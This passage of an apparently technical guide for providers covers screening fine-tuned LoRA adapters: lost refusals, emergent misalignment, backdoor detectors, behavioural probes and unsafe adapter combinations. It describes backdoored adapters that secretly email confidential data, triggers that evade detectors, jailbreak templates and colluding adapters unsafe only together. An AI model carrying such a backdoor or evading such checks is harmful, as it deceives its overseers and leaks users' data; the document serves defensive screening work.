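| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% |
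| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

All 72 adapters trained on instruction data made the model more compliant with harmful requests. Adapters trained on task data mostly stayed within a few percentage points of the base model, but training on GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance from 1.0% to between 24% and 36%. That exception is a reason not to approve task adapters based on their training data alone.

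Cao and colleagues also examined why refusals weaken. On each base model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a request is harmful, and applied it unchanged to the adapted versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened. The adapted models apparently kept the information that a request was harmful but acted on it less often.

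A monitor that reads the base model's internal activations at the end of the request may keep working when the provider adds an ordinary adapter, although its separation dropped to 84% on requests from unfamiliar sources. A reading taken just before the answer ranks adapters for the same base model by how much refusal they have lost, without generating or grading any answers. This second reading doesn't translate into a compliance rate, and the study did not include adapters built to deceive, so it can supplement the full test but not replace it.

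### When safety held

Some adapters leave safety unchanged or improve it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K and chose the version of each with the best mathematics score. The rate of harmful answers rose by less than two percentage points in three of the models. It fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in the fourth, the Qwen model with an unusually unsafe base.

The training data seem to matter most, and not only their subject matter. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the original answers with the base model's own. Training on these reduced safety much less than training on the originals, which suggests that the damage comes from pulling the model towards an unfamiliar way of answering rather than from training itself. This explanation would also fit the difference between instruction and task data, though neither study tests that connection.

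The way a tenant trains an adapter also matters. Cao and colleagues found that retraining all the weights of two models on instruction data gave compliance rates of 41% to 84%, well above most of the LoRA results for the same models. Qi and colleagues found that larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more harm. The evidence on training time conflicts. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful answers increased or stayed high over five passes through the data, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same laboratory, usually saw them rise in the first two passes and then fall. An earlier version from the same run may behave differently from the finished adapter, so a provider has to test the finished one.

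Studies also disagree about the effect of training on GSM8K. Cao and colleagues found no loss of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B after this training, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a small increase in harmful answers. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a repair method, reports a substantial loss of refusals for the same model and dataset. The studies used different training settings and test requests, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

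Adapters trained with identical settings can differ in how often they comply with harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained three adapters for Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca, changing only the random seed, and the adapters complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of harmful requests. The median spread between seeds was 5 points. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models on 440 requests, and one model scored from 73% to 82% harmful depending on the seed. An approval should therefore cover one exact file. If the tenant retrains the adapter, even on the same data with the same settings, the provider has to test it again.

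In the same study, GPT-4o-mini gave fewer harmful answers after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or when the model answers. If so, a provider that controls the training process can prevent much of the damage.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A refusal test covers only harmful requests, but an adapter can also make the model behave badly on innocent ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code and found disturbing behaviour unrelated to programming, such as claims that humans should be enslaved. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of such answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. It also describes a set of nine rank-1 adapters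 that misaligned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model while its answers stayed coherent more than 99% of the time, so neither fluent answers nor a small adapter rules out misalignment.

Training on bad advice in a field like finance can also make a model misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. A tenant who trains an adapter on carelessly assembled financial advice could plausibly cause a milder version of this by accident.

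To catch this, the test needs ordinary open-ended questions, such as what the model wishes for or what it would advise somebody who is bored, with the answers graded for hostile or dangerous content. The questions must be varied because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions. The test should also include prompts that resemble the tenant's training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, hid the misbehaviour from general tests, but the model still misbehaved on prompts like those used in training.

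Reading the training data can't replace these tests. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports experiments in which a misaligned model generated number sequences and the researchers removed any with sinister associations. Training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider sends 300 harmful requests to a base model and to the same model with a tenant's adapter, using the same system prompt and a temperature of zero for both. The base model refuses 294 and the adapted model refuses 279. For simplicity, every answer that isn't a refusal counts as harmful.

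| | Adapted model refuses | Adapted model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | 276 | 18 | 294 |
| Base model answers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 279 | 21 | 300 |

The refusal rate falls 5 points, from 98% to 93%. This means the number of harmful answers rises from 6 to 21, three and a half times as many.

The uncertainty in the drop depends on the requests where the two models differ. With 18 refusals lost, 3 gained and 300 requests in all, the standard error is

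√(18 + 3 − (18 − 3)²/300) / 300 = 4.5/300 = 1.5 points

An approximate 95% interval for the drop is 5.0 ± 3.3 points, or 1.7 to 8.3 points. The margin is 1.96 standard errors (2.94 points) plus a correction of 1/300 (0.33 points) because the counts are whole numbers.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the adapter had no effect on the overall likelihood of refusal, each of the 21 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3, in either direction, would then be about 0.0015. The provider can be fairly sure that the adapter weakens refusals on requests of this kind.

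This calculation assumes the grader's labels are correct. If a grader mislabels 2% of answers at random, a comparison of two runs of 300 will show about 12 changes that never happened. Reading 21 pairs of answers by hand takes about an hour and is worthwhile, because Kadadekar's manual review of 63 changed answers in the batching study described earlier confirmed only 17. The reviewer should also sample some unchanged pairs, since the grader may have made the same mistake twice.

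### Setting a pass mark

None of these studies works out how large a drop is acceptable. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points, but they use that threshold only to sort models into two groups. By that standard, the adapter in the example would not count as weakening refusal, even though it more than tripled the number of harmful answers.

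One workable rule is to set the largest acceptable drop before testing, say 3 points, and to pass an adapter only if the upper end of its interval is below that. The example fails because its interval reaches 8.3 points. An adapter that lost 3 refusals and gained 3 would pass, with an interval of about 1.9 points either side of zero. The rule also prevents an adapter from passing because it was tested too little. With only 50 requests, one lost refusal and one gained, the interval would reach 7.5 points. Meeting a stricter limit of 1 point takes nearly a thousand requests, even if only 2% of the answers change and the losses and gains balance.

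The provider also needs an absolute limit on the share of harmful requests an adapter answers. An adapter for the Qwen model with the unsafe base could answer a quarter of them and still be no worse than that base. False refusals need a limit too, or tenants will learn to pass by submitting adapters that refuse too much. The provider can return a failing adapter to the tenant or send it for repair.

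An adapter can have a good average refusal rate and still have a serious weakness in one category. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data consistently weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories. Suppose the 300 requests in the example cover ten categories of 30, and 12 of the 18 lost refusals concern fraud. If the base refused all 30 fraud requests, the refusal rate for fraud has dropped from 100% to 60%, while the rate across the other nine categories has dropped by about one point. The provider should set separate limits for the categories it considers most dangerous and test them with more requests, because 30 refusals out of 30 are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

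Testing each request only once can also miss harmful answers. Fraser and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.7, one of their models scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, a user who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one. They recommend testing at every setting that users can choose. For the most dangerous requests, the provider should also sample repeatedly and count a request as failed if any attempt produces a harmful answer. Repeated sampling won't reveal a backdoor, however, unless the test happens to include its trigger.

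## Screening an adapter before it is loaded

The refusal test can miss a backdoor, and the provider has to load an unknown file to run the test at all. Screening therefore starts with cheaper checks and adds some that look for hidden behaviour. In order of cost, they cover:

1. the file's format and the shapes of its matrices
2. the base model that the adapter declares
3. the signature and the adapter's origin
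4. statistics of the weights
5. the adapter's answers to probes, including the refusal test
6. human review of whatever looks suspicious.

The first three checks mostly give yes-or-no answers, so software can reject a file without human judgement. Weight statistics and probes give scores, and published studies disagree widely about how far a provider can trust the scores.

### Format and shapes

An adapter file should hold only matrices of numbers. The provider should accept only formats that can't carry code, such as safetensors, and open each file in an isolated process. It can then check the contents against the base model. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a declared rank of 16, A must be 16 × 4096 and B must be 4096 × 16. Every pair must belong to a layer in the base model, and every entry must be a finite number. Some adapter files contain complete replacements for parts of the model, such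 as the layer that turns internal results into token scores. The provider should refuse these, because the weight statistics described below don't cover them.

The file's length matters too, because attackers have hidden programs after the end of the model's data. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. In the main campaign, the attacker appended a remote-control program for Windows to files in GGUF, a common format for models that people run on their own machines. The attacker later altered the chat template, the text pattern that software wraps around each prompt, so that the model printed a command for unpacking the program.

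These were whole models, and a scan can only find the tricks it is designed to detect. Still, the provider can counter both tricks in adapters with simple measures: rejecting any file with unexplained bytes and using its own chat template instead of the tenant's.

File checks stop malicious programs and malformed adapters, but they reveal nothing about what a well-formed adapter has learned.

### Base model, signature and origin

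An adapter's configuration file names the base model that the tenant trained it on, but the name alone is weak evidence. Two versions of a model often have matrices of the same size, so an adapter for one will load on the other without an error, even though nobody trained those weights together. The provider should ask for a fingerprint of the base model's weights (a short code computed from the whole file) and compare it with that of the version it serves. A tenant can still give a false fingerprint, so every later test has to run on the exact base model that will serve the adapter.

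A signature shows that a file came from whoever holds a certain key and that nobody has changed it since. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, recommends recording who trained an adapter, from which base model and on what data, and then signing that record. The provider can then detect when an intruder has swapped one file for another, and knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. Signing doesn't detect a malicious adapter signed by the tenant who made it, or one that an honest tenant trained on data somebody else had poisoned. The record is most reliable when the provider runs the training itself, since it then knows the data and settings firsthand.

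The tenant should also state in a few sentences what the adapter is supposed to change. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) calls this statement a brief. The brief helps because the same change can be an attack in one adapter and the purpose of another. For example, a company moving its services to a new internal domain may want its coding assistant to write different web addresses.

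### Weight statistics

A backdoor is often a simple rule that produces a particular output when a trigger appears. Some researchers therefore expect it to leave a simple pattern in the weights, and look for that pattern in the singular values of the adapter's correction BA. A correction of rank r has up to r singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, and each measures how strongly the correction acts in one direction. If one value is much larger than the others, the correction acts mostly in a single direction.

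In February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. It reads the corrections to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one late layer, the 21st, and computes five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the correction, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)
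- the share of the largest singular value, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of singular value j
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

For example, one rank-4 correction might have singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and another 4, 3, 3, 3. Both sets sum to 13. In the first, the largest value has a share of 0.77 and the entropy of the shares is 0.79. In the second, the largest share is 0.31 and the entropy is 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4 = 1.39. The detector's premise is that backdoored adapters tend to look more like the first.

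The computation is cheap because it never needs the full 4096-by-4096 matrix. Software can factor B into Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ into Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and have length one. Then

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

and the non-zero singular values of BA are those of R₁R₂ᵀ, which is only 16 by 16 for a rank-16 adapter. Kurtosis is the exception, since it depends on the individual entries of BA.

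The scale α/r multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, so it changes the first two statistics but not the other three. A tenant who raised α after approval would make the adapter stronger without changing those three. The provider therefore has to approve and then pin the configuration file as well.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, turns the 20 numbers into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one each for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and tested each on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters. All three classified every test adapter correctly. But the backdoored test adapters used the same two types of trigger as the training adapters, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used in training. With only 50 clean test adapters per model family, the actual false-alarm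 rate for a family could be as high as 6% even though the test produced no false alarms.

Of the five statistics, the most useful single one was the share of the largest value in the Qwen family, kurtosis in Llama and entropy in Gemma. A provider that adds a new base model therefore needs a new collection of adapters, including backdoored ones, to retrain the detector.

*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a detector that reads the raw attention weights instead of summary statistics. It was 98–100% accurate on the kinds of attack it was trained on. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) used adapters from a library of 13,300 to train detectors on one of four attacks and test them on each of the other three. They report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored adapter higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PEFTGuard scored at least 0.996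 on the attack it had trained on. On the others it scored between 0.66 and 0.99, averaging about 0.82.

Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector computes spectral statistics separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. On unfamiliar attacks, it scored about 0.87 on average and 0.60 at worst. These scores measure how well it ranks adapters, which is easier than deciding whether each one is backdoored. To report accuracy, the researchers set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a provider never knows.

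The February detector did much worse in the same study, with AUCs from about 0.37 to 0.64, and failed even on attacks it had trained on. The comparison was not entirely fair. The published detector uses 20 numbers from four matrices, while Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version that combines the attention matrices into five numbers, and the library has only query and value weights. A provider whose tenants leave out two of the four matrices would still face the same gap.

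### Can weights predict harmful answers?

Most of these detectors look for triggers, but a provider also wants to know whether an adapter makes the model comply with harmful requests in general. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) compares the singular values and directions of 38 adapters made for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were healthy. Eight came from preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers, with the labels reversed so that it favoured the more harmful one. Another six learned to favour the less helpful answer, and most of the rest came from a method that writes a chosen behaviour directly into the matrices without training.

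A classifier separated healthy adapters from altered ones with an AUC of 1.00 on 11 test adapters. Across 24 adapters, its score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of 330 harmful requests that the model answered. The model answered 26.6% of the requests on average with adapters trained towards harm, compared with 11.2% with healthy ones.

This is promising, but the healthy adapters were trained to imitate good answers and the harmful ones by preference training, so the classifier may partly have detected the training method. Paul also tested a classifier trained on the preference-trained adapters against those made without training. It scored all of these as healthier than every preference-trained adapter, an AUC of 0.00. The adapters made without training produced incoherent text, so no tenant would submit one, but the result shows that a detector can be confidently wrong about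 adapters made by a method missing from its training data.

The score also responds to changes that have little to do with harm. The adapters trained to be unhelpful were clearly distinguishable by their weights, yet answered only 15.3% of the harmful requests. Weight statistics could help a provider decide which adapters to test first or most thoroughly, but the provider still needs the refusal test to measure harm.

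### Behavioural probes

Probing means running the adapted model and checking for suspicious answers. The tenant's own accuracy test helps little here. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied adapters that classify prompts as safe or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made the classifier label hijacking attempts as safe when they included a particular citation of an internet standard. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between about 94% and 97% regardless of how well the backdoor worked.

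Lelle's detector adds each of 21 phrases to the start of known hijacking attempts and measures how often the adapter classifies the result as safe. It then computes the average rate across all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and the average. For a clean adapter, the highest rate was 2% and the average was close to zero. For an adapter with a partly working backdoor, one phrase got the attempts classified as safe 53% of the time, while the average was 9%, a gap of 44 points. For a fully working backdoor, several phrases succeeded, and the average rose to 32%.

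The test set had 30 backdoored adapters and 4 clean ones, all for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. With a threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters, both measures caught all 30, even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list of phrases. They still caught them because the backdoor responded to almost any citation of a standard from the same series, and five such citations remained on the list. When Lelle removed those as well, the two measures caught 25 and 26 of the 30. All the missed adapters had backdoors that worked only part of the time.

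It is hard to predict which similar phrases will also activate a trigger. Citations in the same format from other organisations worked only 17% of the time. However, a similar adapter for a small Llama model responded to any phrase that began with the trigger's first word. In another experiment, Lelle used a longer trigger made of common words, and the gap measure failed completely when no probe resembled it. A provider therefore needs a broad and changing set of probes, and a pass means only that no probe came close enough to a trigger.

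Lelle's task was also easy to score because it had only one dangerous answer. An adapter for a general assistant can misbehave in many ways, and the misbehaviour may not appear in the answer. In September 2026, Red Hat reproduced a backdoored adapter that emails confidential research data to an outsider while giving the user a normal reply. With the adapter loaded, the model leaked data on both prompts that contained confidential material, but not on the two control prompts. The base model leaked nothing on any of the four. A format check would not have stopped the adapter, because it was an ordinary safetensors file.

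Four prompts are too few to measure how often such an adapter misbehaves, but they show that the test environment must log every tool call and its contents. A grader that read only the replies would have passed this adapter. The provider has a better chance of hitting the trigger because it was a topic rather than a secret phrase. Realistic prompts from the tenant's field, filled with invented confidential data, would probably set it off.

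### Comparing outputs without the trigger

Bulut's November 2026 study found backdoors without guessing any triggers. The backdoored models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. They wrote code for web requests, and when the trigger appeared, that code sent the request to a different host. Bulut tested 48 backdoored and 48 clean LoRA adapters in two ways.

The first screening method used a one-page summary of each adapter's weights. A script worked out which tokens the change in weights affected most, without running any text through the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the summary along with the brief, and flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters and none of the clean ones.

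The second method compared outputs. The base model and the adapted model each read the same six ordinary tasks with correct answers, twelve passes in all. At every position, the script compared the two models' next-token probabilities. It listed tokens that the adapter had made at least twice as likely at the same kind of place in at least three tasks. GPT-6 Astra then read the list for each adapter and flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 1 of the 48 clean ones. A simple threshold on the same comparison flagged 25 backdoored adapters and no clean ones.

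The comparison works because training on the backdoor also changes the model's predictions when the trigger is absent. Just before the correct ending of a host name, the wrong ending had become more likely, though usually not likely enough to appear in the code. A test that checks only the finished answers would miss this. However, the six tasks have to resemble those the backdoor affects, so the provider should take them from the tenant's own field and compare several kinds of task.

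All the backdoored adapters made the same sort of change, so the detection rate of 41 out of 48 may not hold for subtler ones. Bulut tested other changes only on models with all their transformer layers retrained. The reader used weight summaries of those models to detect 40 of 47 main backdoors, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name.

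### Why the results disagree

| Method | Result in familiar conditions | Result after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Five statistics per matrix (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 100% correct in three model families | AUC 0.37–0.64 for a reduced version on another collection |
| Raw attention weights (*PEFTGuard*) | 98–100% correct | Average AUC of 0.82 on unseen attacks |
| Statistics per attention head (Pitzalis and colleagues) | AUC 0.998 or higher | Average AUC of 0.87 on unseen attacks |
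| Spread of weight sizes (Lelle) | AUC 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-weight model | AUC 0.65 on a 7-billion-weight model |
| Phrase probes (Lelle) | 30 of 30 caught | 25 or 26 of 30 with no probe close to the trigger |
| Weight summary (Bulut) | 40 of 47 retrained models caught | 0 of 48 LoRA adapters caught |
| Output comparison (Bulut) | 46 of 47 retrained models caught | 41 of 48 LoRA adapters caught |

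Much of the disagreement comes from the adapters used for training and calibration. A classifier learns whatever separates its two groups, which may be a particular attack, dataset or training method. The results can be fragile. Lelle's weight measure, which records how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread across the model's matrices, separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on the small Qwen model. On the larger one, the random starting values of training affected the measure more than the backdoor did. Even on the small model, the threshold set for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The phrase probes, however, still worked on the larger model with their original thresholds.

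The detectors also examine different parts of the model. Bulut's summary relied heavily on the last feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately after attention. The adapters changed only attention, so half the summary was empty. The other half mentioned the telltale word for 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and the reader flagged none of them.

Lelle found that in adapters that changed both the attention and feed-forward layers, undoing one feed-forward matrix in the middle and late layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, while undoing the value matrices in attention made no meaningful difference. Puertolas Merenciano, Pitzalis and the PEFTGuard team examined only attention weights. A backdoor in the feed-forward layers may still leave traces in those weights, but a provider can't assume it will, especially as three quarters of the public adapters in Kliukovkin's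 census change both kinds of layer.

Finally, these attackers weren't trying to escape the detectors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about their method, and they acknowledge that one who did could try to make the pattern less visible. Bulut didn't test such an attacker either. A provider that publishes its exact statistics and thresholds lets a malicious tenant train an adapter against them. Rejection notices can reveal the same information if tenants can resubmit without limit, so the provider should limit resubmissions and keep some probes secret.

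Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that a defence's success depended on the base model's design and safety training. Defences for one stage of training rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

On this evidence, the output comparison is the better choice for checking every adapter, because it did well on LoRA and doesn't need backdoored examples. It needs some clean adapters to show which changes are normal. Weight statistics are worth adding if the provider has calibrated them on its own base model, at the same rank and for the same set of matrices. Every adapter should still get the standard probes, and those with high weight-statistic scores should get more.

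### False alarms and human review

Malicious adapters are probably rare, so even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose tenants submit 10,000 adapters and 50 are malicious. A detector that flags 95% of malicious adapters catches about 47 of them and misses two or three. If it also flags 1% of the 9,950 clean ones, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only about a third of the flagged adapters are malicious. With 5 malicious adapters instead of 50, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

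A provider can combine two checks, but it has to choose whether to reduce misses or false flags. Suppose the two checks err independently and the second performs as the output comparison did on Bulut's adapters, catching 41 of 48 and wrongly flagging 1 of 48.

| When the provider flags an adapter | Malicious adapters caught (of 50) | Clean adapters flagged (of 9,950) |
|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | About 47 | About 100 |
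| Both checks flag it | About 41 | About 2 |
| Either check flags it | Nearly 50 | About 305 |

Requiring both checks to flag an adapter removes nearly all the false alarms and cuts the number of reviews from about 147 to about 43, but it misses about nine malicious adapters. The reduction in reviews would not justify those misses if one of the adapters could leak a hospital's records. Accepting a flag from either check catches nearly all the malicious adapters but requires about 350 reviews. The actual number caught will be lower if both checks miss the same attacks, such as a backdoor in a part of the model that neither examines.

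The 1% rate is optimistic. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean adapters, a provider has to test about 300 clean ones without a false alarm. Lelle tested only 4 clean adapters, and having no false alarms among them is consistent with a true rate as high as about 50%. Bulut's one false alarm in 48 is consistent with a rate of nearly 10%. Providers can test more, because they can collect hundreds of adapters that their own training service made from data they have inspected.

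Human review comes last because it is the slowest check. If each case takes two hours, the 147 flags from the first check alone would take about 300 hours. The reviewer needs the brief, the training data if the tenant will share it, and the evidence behind the flag. A list of the tokens that became more likely is more useful than a score alone, because the reviewer can ask the tenant about them.

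A language model can do part of the screening. In Bulut's tests on retrained models, GPT-6 Astra correctly described the hidden change in all 40 backdoored models that it flagged from the weight summary. When the brief permitted that change, it flagged only 1 of 47. The screening depends on an honest brief, so a person should question a tenant whose brief permits something unusual, such as sending data to an outside address.

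Reviewers can judge intent and context better than the automatic checks, but they can't find a trigger by reading an adapter's matrices, and harmful training data may look harmless. They should also examine a random sample of the adapters that passed, because reviewing only flagged adapters would show the provider the checks' false alarms but not their misses.

### What providers and vendors publish

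Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware scanning as part of the first line of defence. This scanning corresponds to the file check at the start of the sequence, and Microsoft offers it for high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. A provider with many tenants would have to scan every upload, because a private adapter with a few dozen users will never be highly visible. Microsoft treats behaviour hidden in the weights as a separate problem that needs different tools.

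Microsoft has developed a scanner for that problem, and it belongs with the behavioural probes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner is based on three signals. A trigger draws the model's attention in a distinctive pattern, separate from the rest of the prompt, and makes its output much less random. Backdoored models also tend to reveal memorised pieces of the data used to poison them, including triggers. Partial or approximate versions of a trigger can still work, as Lelle found with citations. If adapters leak their triggers in the same way, a provider could use the leaked text as probes, which would be much better than guessing phrases.

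Red Hat recommends signatures, a record of origin, and a security test before an adapter moves into production. The test should include prompts that ought not to lead to any tool use, prompts with confidential-looking content, and planted inputs that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. Red Hat warns that accuracy on the intended task is not a security test. Its recommendations rely on records and behaviour rather than weight statistics, which seems reasonable because those statistics transfer badly between models.

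Security vendors have begun to sell or describe their own detectors. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Because this is a vendor's result, a provider should test the detector on its own adapters before relying on it. The test should include hundreds of clean adapters, backdoors the vendor has not seen, and adapters that change different sets of matrices.

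Some backdoors will get through all of these checks, but a monitor can look for them while the adapter is in use. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) monitor matrix A's output before B expands it. They found that at about 5% of the places where an adapter attaches to the model, this output stays steady on clean inputs and jumps sharply when a trigger appears. The provider can identify those places during screening, using only clean prompts, and monitor them afterwards. This suits unmerged serving, where the server already computes A's output for each request. A merged server would have to keep A and compute that output separately.

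## Approving adapters that are used in combination

Screening examines one adapter at a time, but some services apply two or more to the same request, which creates a model that nobody has tested.

### When a request gets several adapters

Tenants usually combine adapters to stack skills. LoRAX, Predibase's open-source serving engine, can merge several adapters for each request. Predibase's *Merging Adapters* gives the example of separate adapters for database queries, customer-support emails and information extraction. When these are merged, users don't have to know which one their question needs. Each request can also set a weight for each adapter, so the same files can produce many different models.

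A provider may also keep a shared adapter, for a house style or a field such as coding, and apply it together with each tenant's own adapter. Other combinations happen before deployment. *Multi-Adapter PEFT*, a page in the manual for the model-training toolkit Ludwig, shows how to merge a coding adapter and a chat adapter with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and save the result as a new adapter.

*MoLoRA*, by Shah and Wagle, describes a different design, in which the server loads several adapters and a trained router chooses one for each token. Providers have an incentive to combine adapters this way, since the paper reports that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights outperformed the 8-billion version on four reasoning benchmarks when it used this design. The server never adds the adapters' weights together, but a token processed with one adapter can still attend to keys and values computed with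 another. A provider should therefore treat the router and its adapters as a combination and test them together.

### Why two passes don't guarantee a third

When a server adds two adapters to a weight matrix, the changes to the weights add exactly:

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

The model's behaviour doesn't add in this way. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for helping, and that the base model's score for refusing some harmful request is 4 points higher. Adapter 1 and adapter 2 each reduce this margin to 1.5 when used alone, so the model still refuses. If the two reductions of 2.5 points add when the adapters are combined, the margin becomes −1 and the model answers, even though a refusal test of either adapter alone would have shown no change.

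The effects may not even add. A model applies its matrices one after another. If adapter 1 adds D₁ to one matrix and adapter 2 adds D₂ to the next, then, leaving out the steps in between, the two matrices together give

(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂D₁ + D₂W₁ + D₂D₁

The last term exists only when both adapters are present, so testing each one alone can't measure it. Adapters can therefore interact even if they change different matrices.

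In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers trained one version of a small Gemma model to classify prompts as harmful or harmless and another to refuse harmful prompts, then merged the two by four standard methods. The merged models still refused, but they largely lost the ability to classify. Refusal persisted because its weight changes were four to five times larger in each layer, even though the two sets of changes were nearly perpendicular, which might suggest little interference. A tenant's large adapter might overwrite a small one trained for caution in the same way, although the study didn't test that.

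### What ordinary adapters do to each other

Most combinations involve no malice, and the damage is usually to the model's abilities. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added together four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Scores fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a coding test, even though the set included adapters for both subjects. Halving every adapter's weight raised the scores to 70.5% and 56.1%.

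Faulty adapters make this worse. When the set included an adapter trained for the older Llama 3, the loss on GSM8K roughly doubled, to 21.7 points. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only 7.5% passed checks that they were made for the declared base model and that they changed its weights by more than a trivial amount. Ordinary screening already includes the first check, and the provider should add the second before testing any combination.

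Merging seems to weaken safety too. *LoRI* (2025) merged ordinary adapters for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety, and found that performance fell most on code generation and safety.

A combination can also look safe on a standard refusal test and fail when users rephrase their requests. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged either a mathematics adapter or an "uncensored" fine-tune into three base models, using four merging methods and five strengths. On fixed harmful requests, the mathematics merges of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as their base models. When the researchers put the same kind of request into publicly known jailbreak templates, the attack success rate was 66–76% for the Qwen merges and 22–24% for the Llama ones. Each of the 120 merged models contained only one added skill, so the study didn't test pairs,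 but its results show that a test of a pair should include rephrased requests.

Much of Qwen's weakness was already in the base model, whose attack success rate rose from 24% to 48% under an automated search for wordings that make attacks succeed. A provider should therefore include reworded requests in the combination test and run the same requests on the base model. Otherwise it may blame the adapters for a weakness that was already in the base model, or miss one that the adapters added.

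### Adapters built to fail together

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that an attacker can make two adapters that are safe alone but unsafe together. One adapter changed writing style and the other improved mathematics, and each did its stated job well. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 0% with either adapter alone. With both, it was 100% according to Llama Guard and 91.1% according to a second grader. The requests contained no trigger phrase. False refusals stayed between 0.4% and 3.0% and general knowledge scores barely moved, so a test of usefulness would not have revealed the attack.

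The rates were lower on HarmBench, a harder set of requests, probably because Ding had trained the adapters on requests from AdvBench. The failure also depended on which adapters were combined, since the model remained largely safe when Ding combined each one with an unrelated coding adapter. Honest tenants are probably unlikely to cause such a complete failure by accident, though Ding tested only one unrelated adapter.

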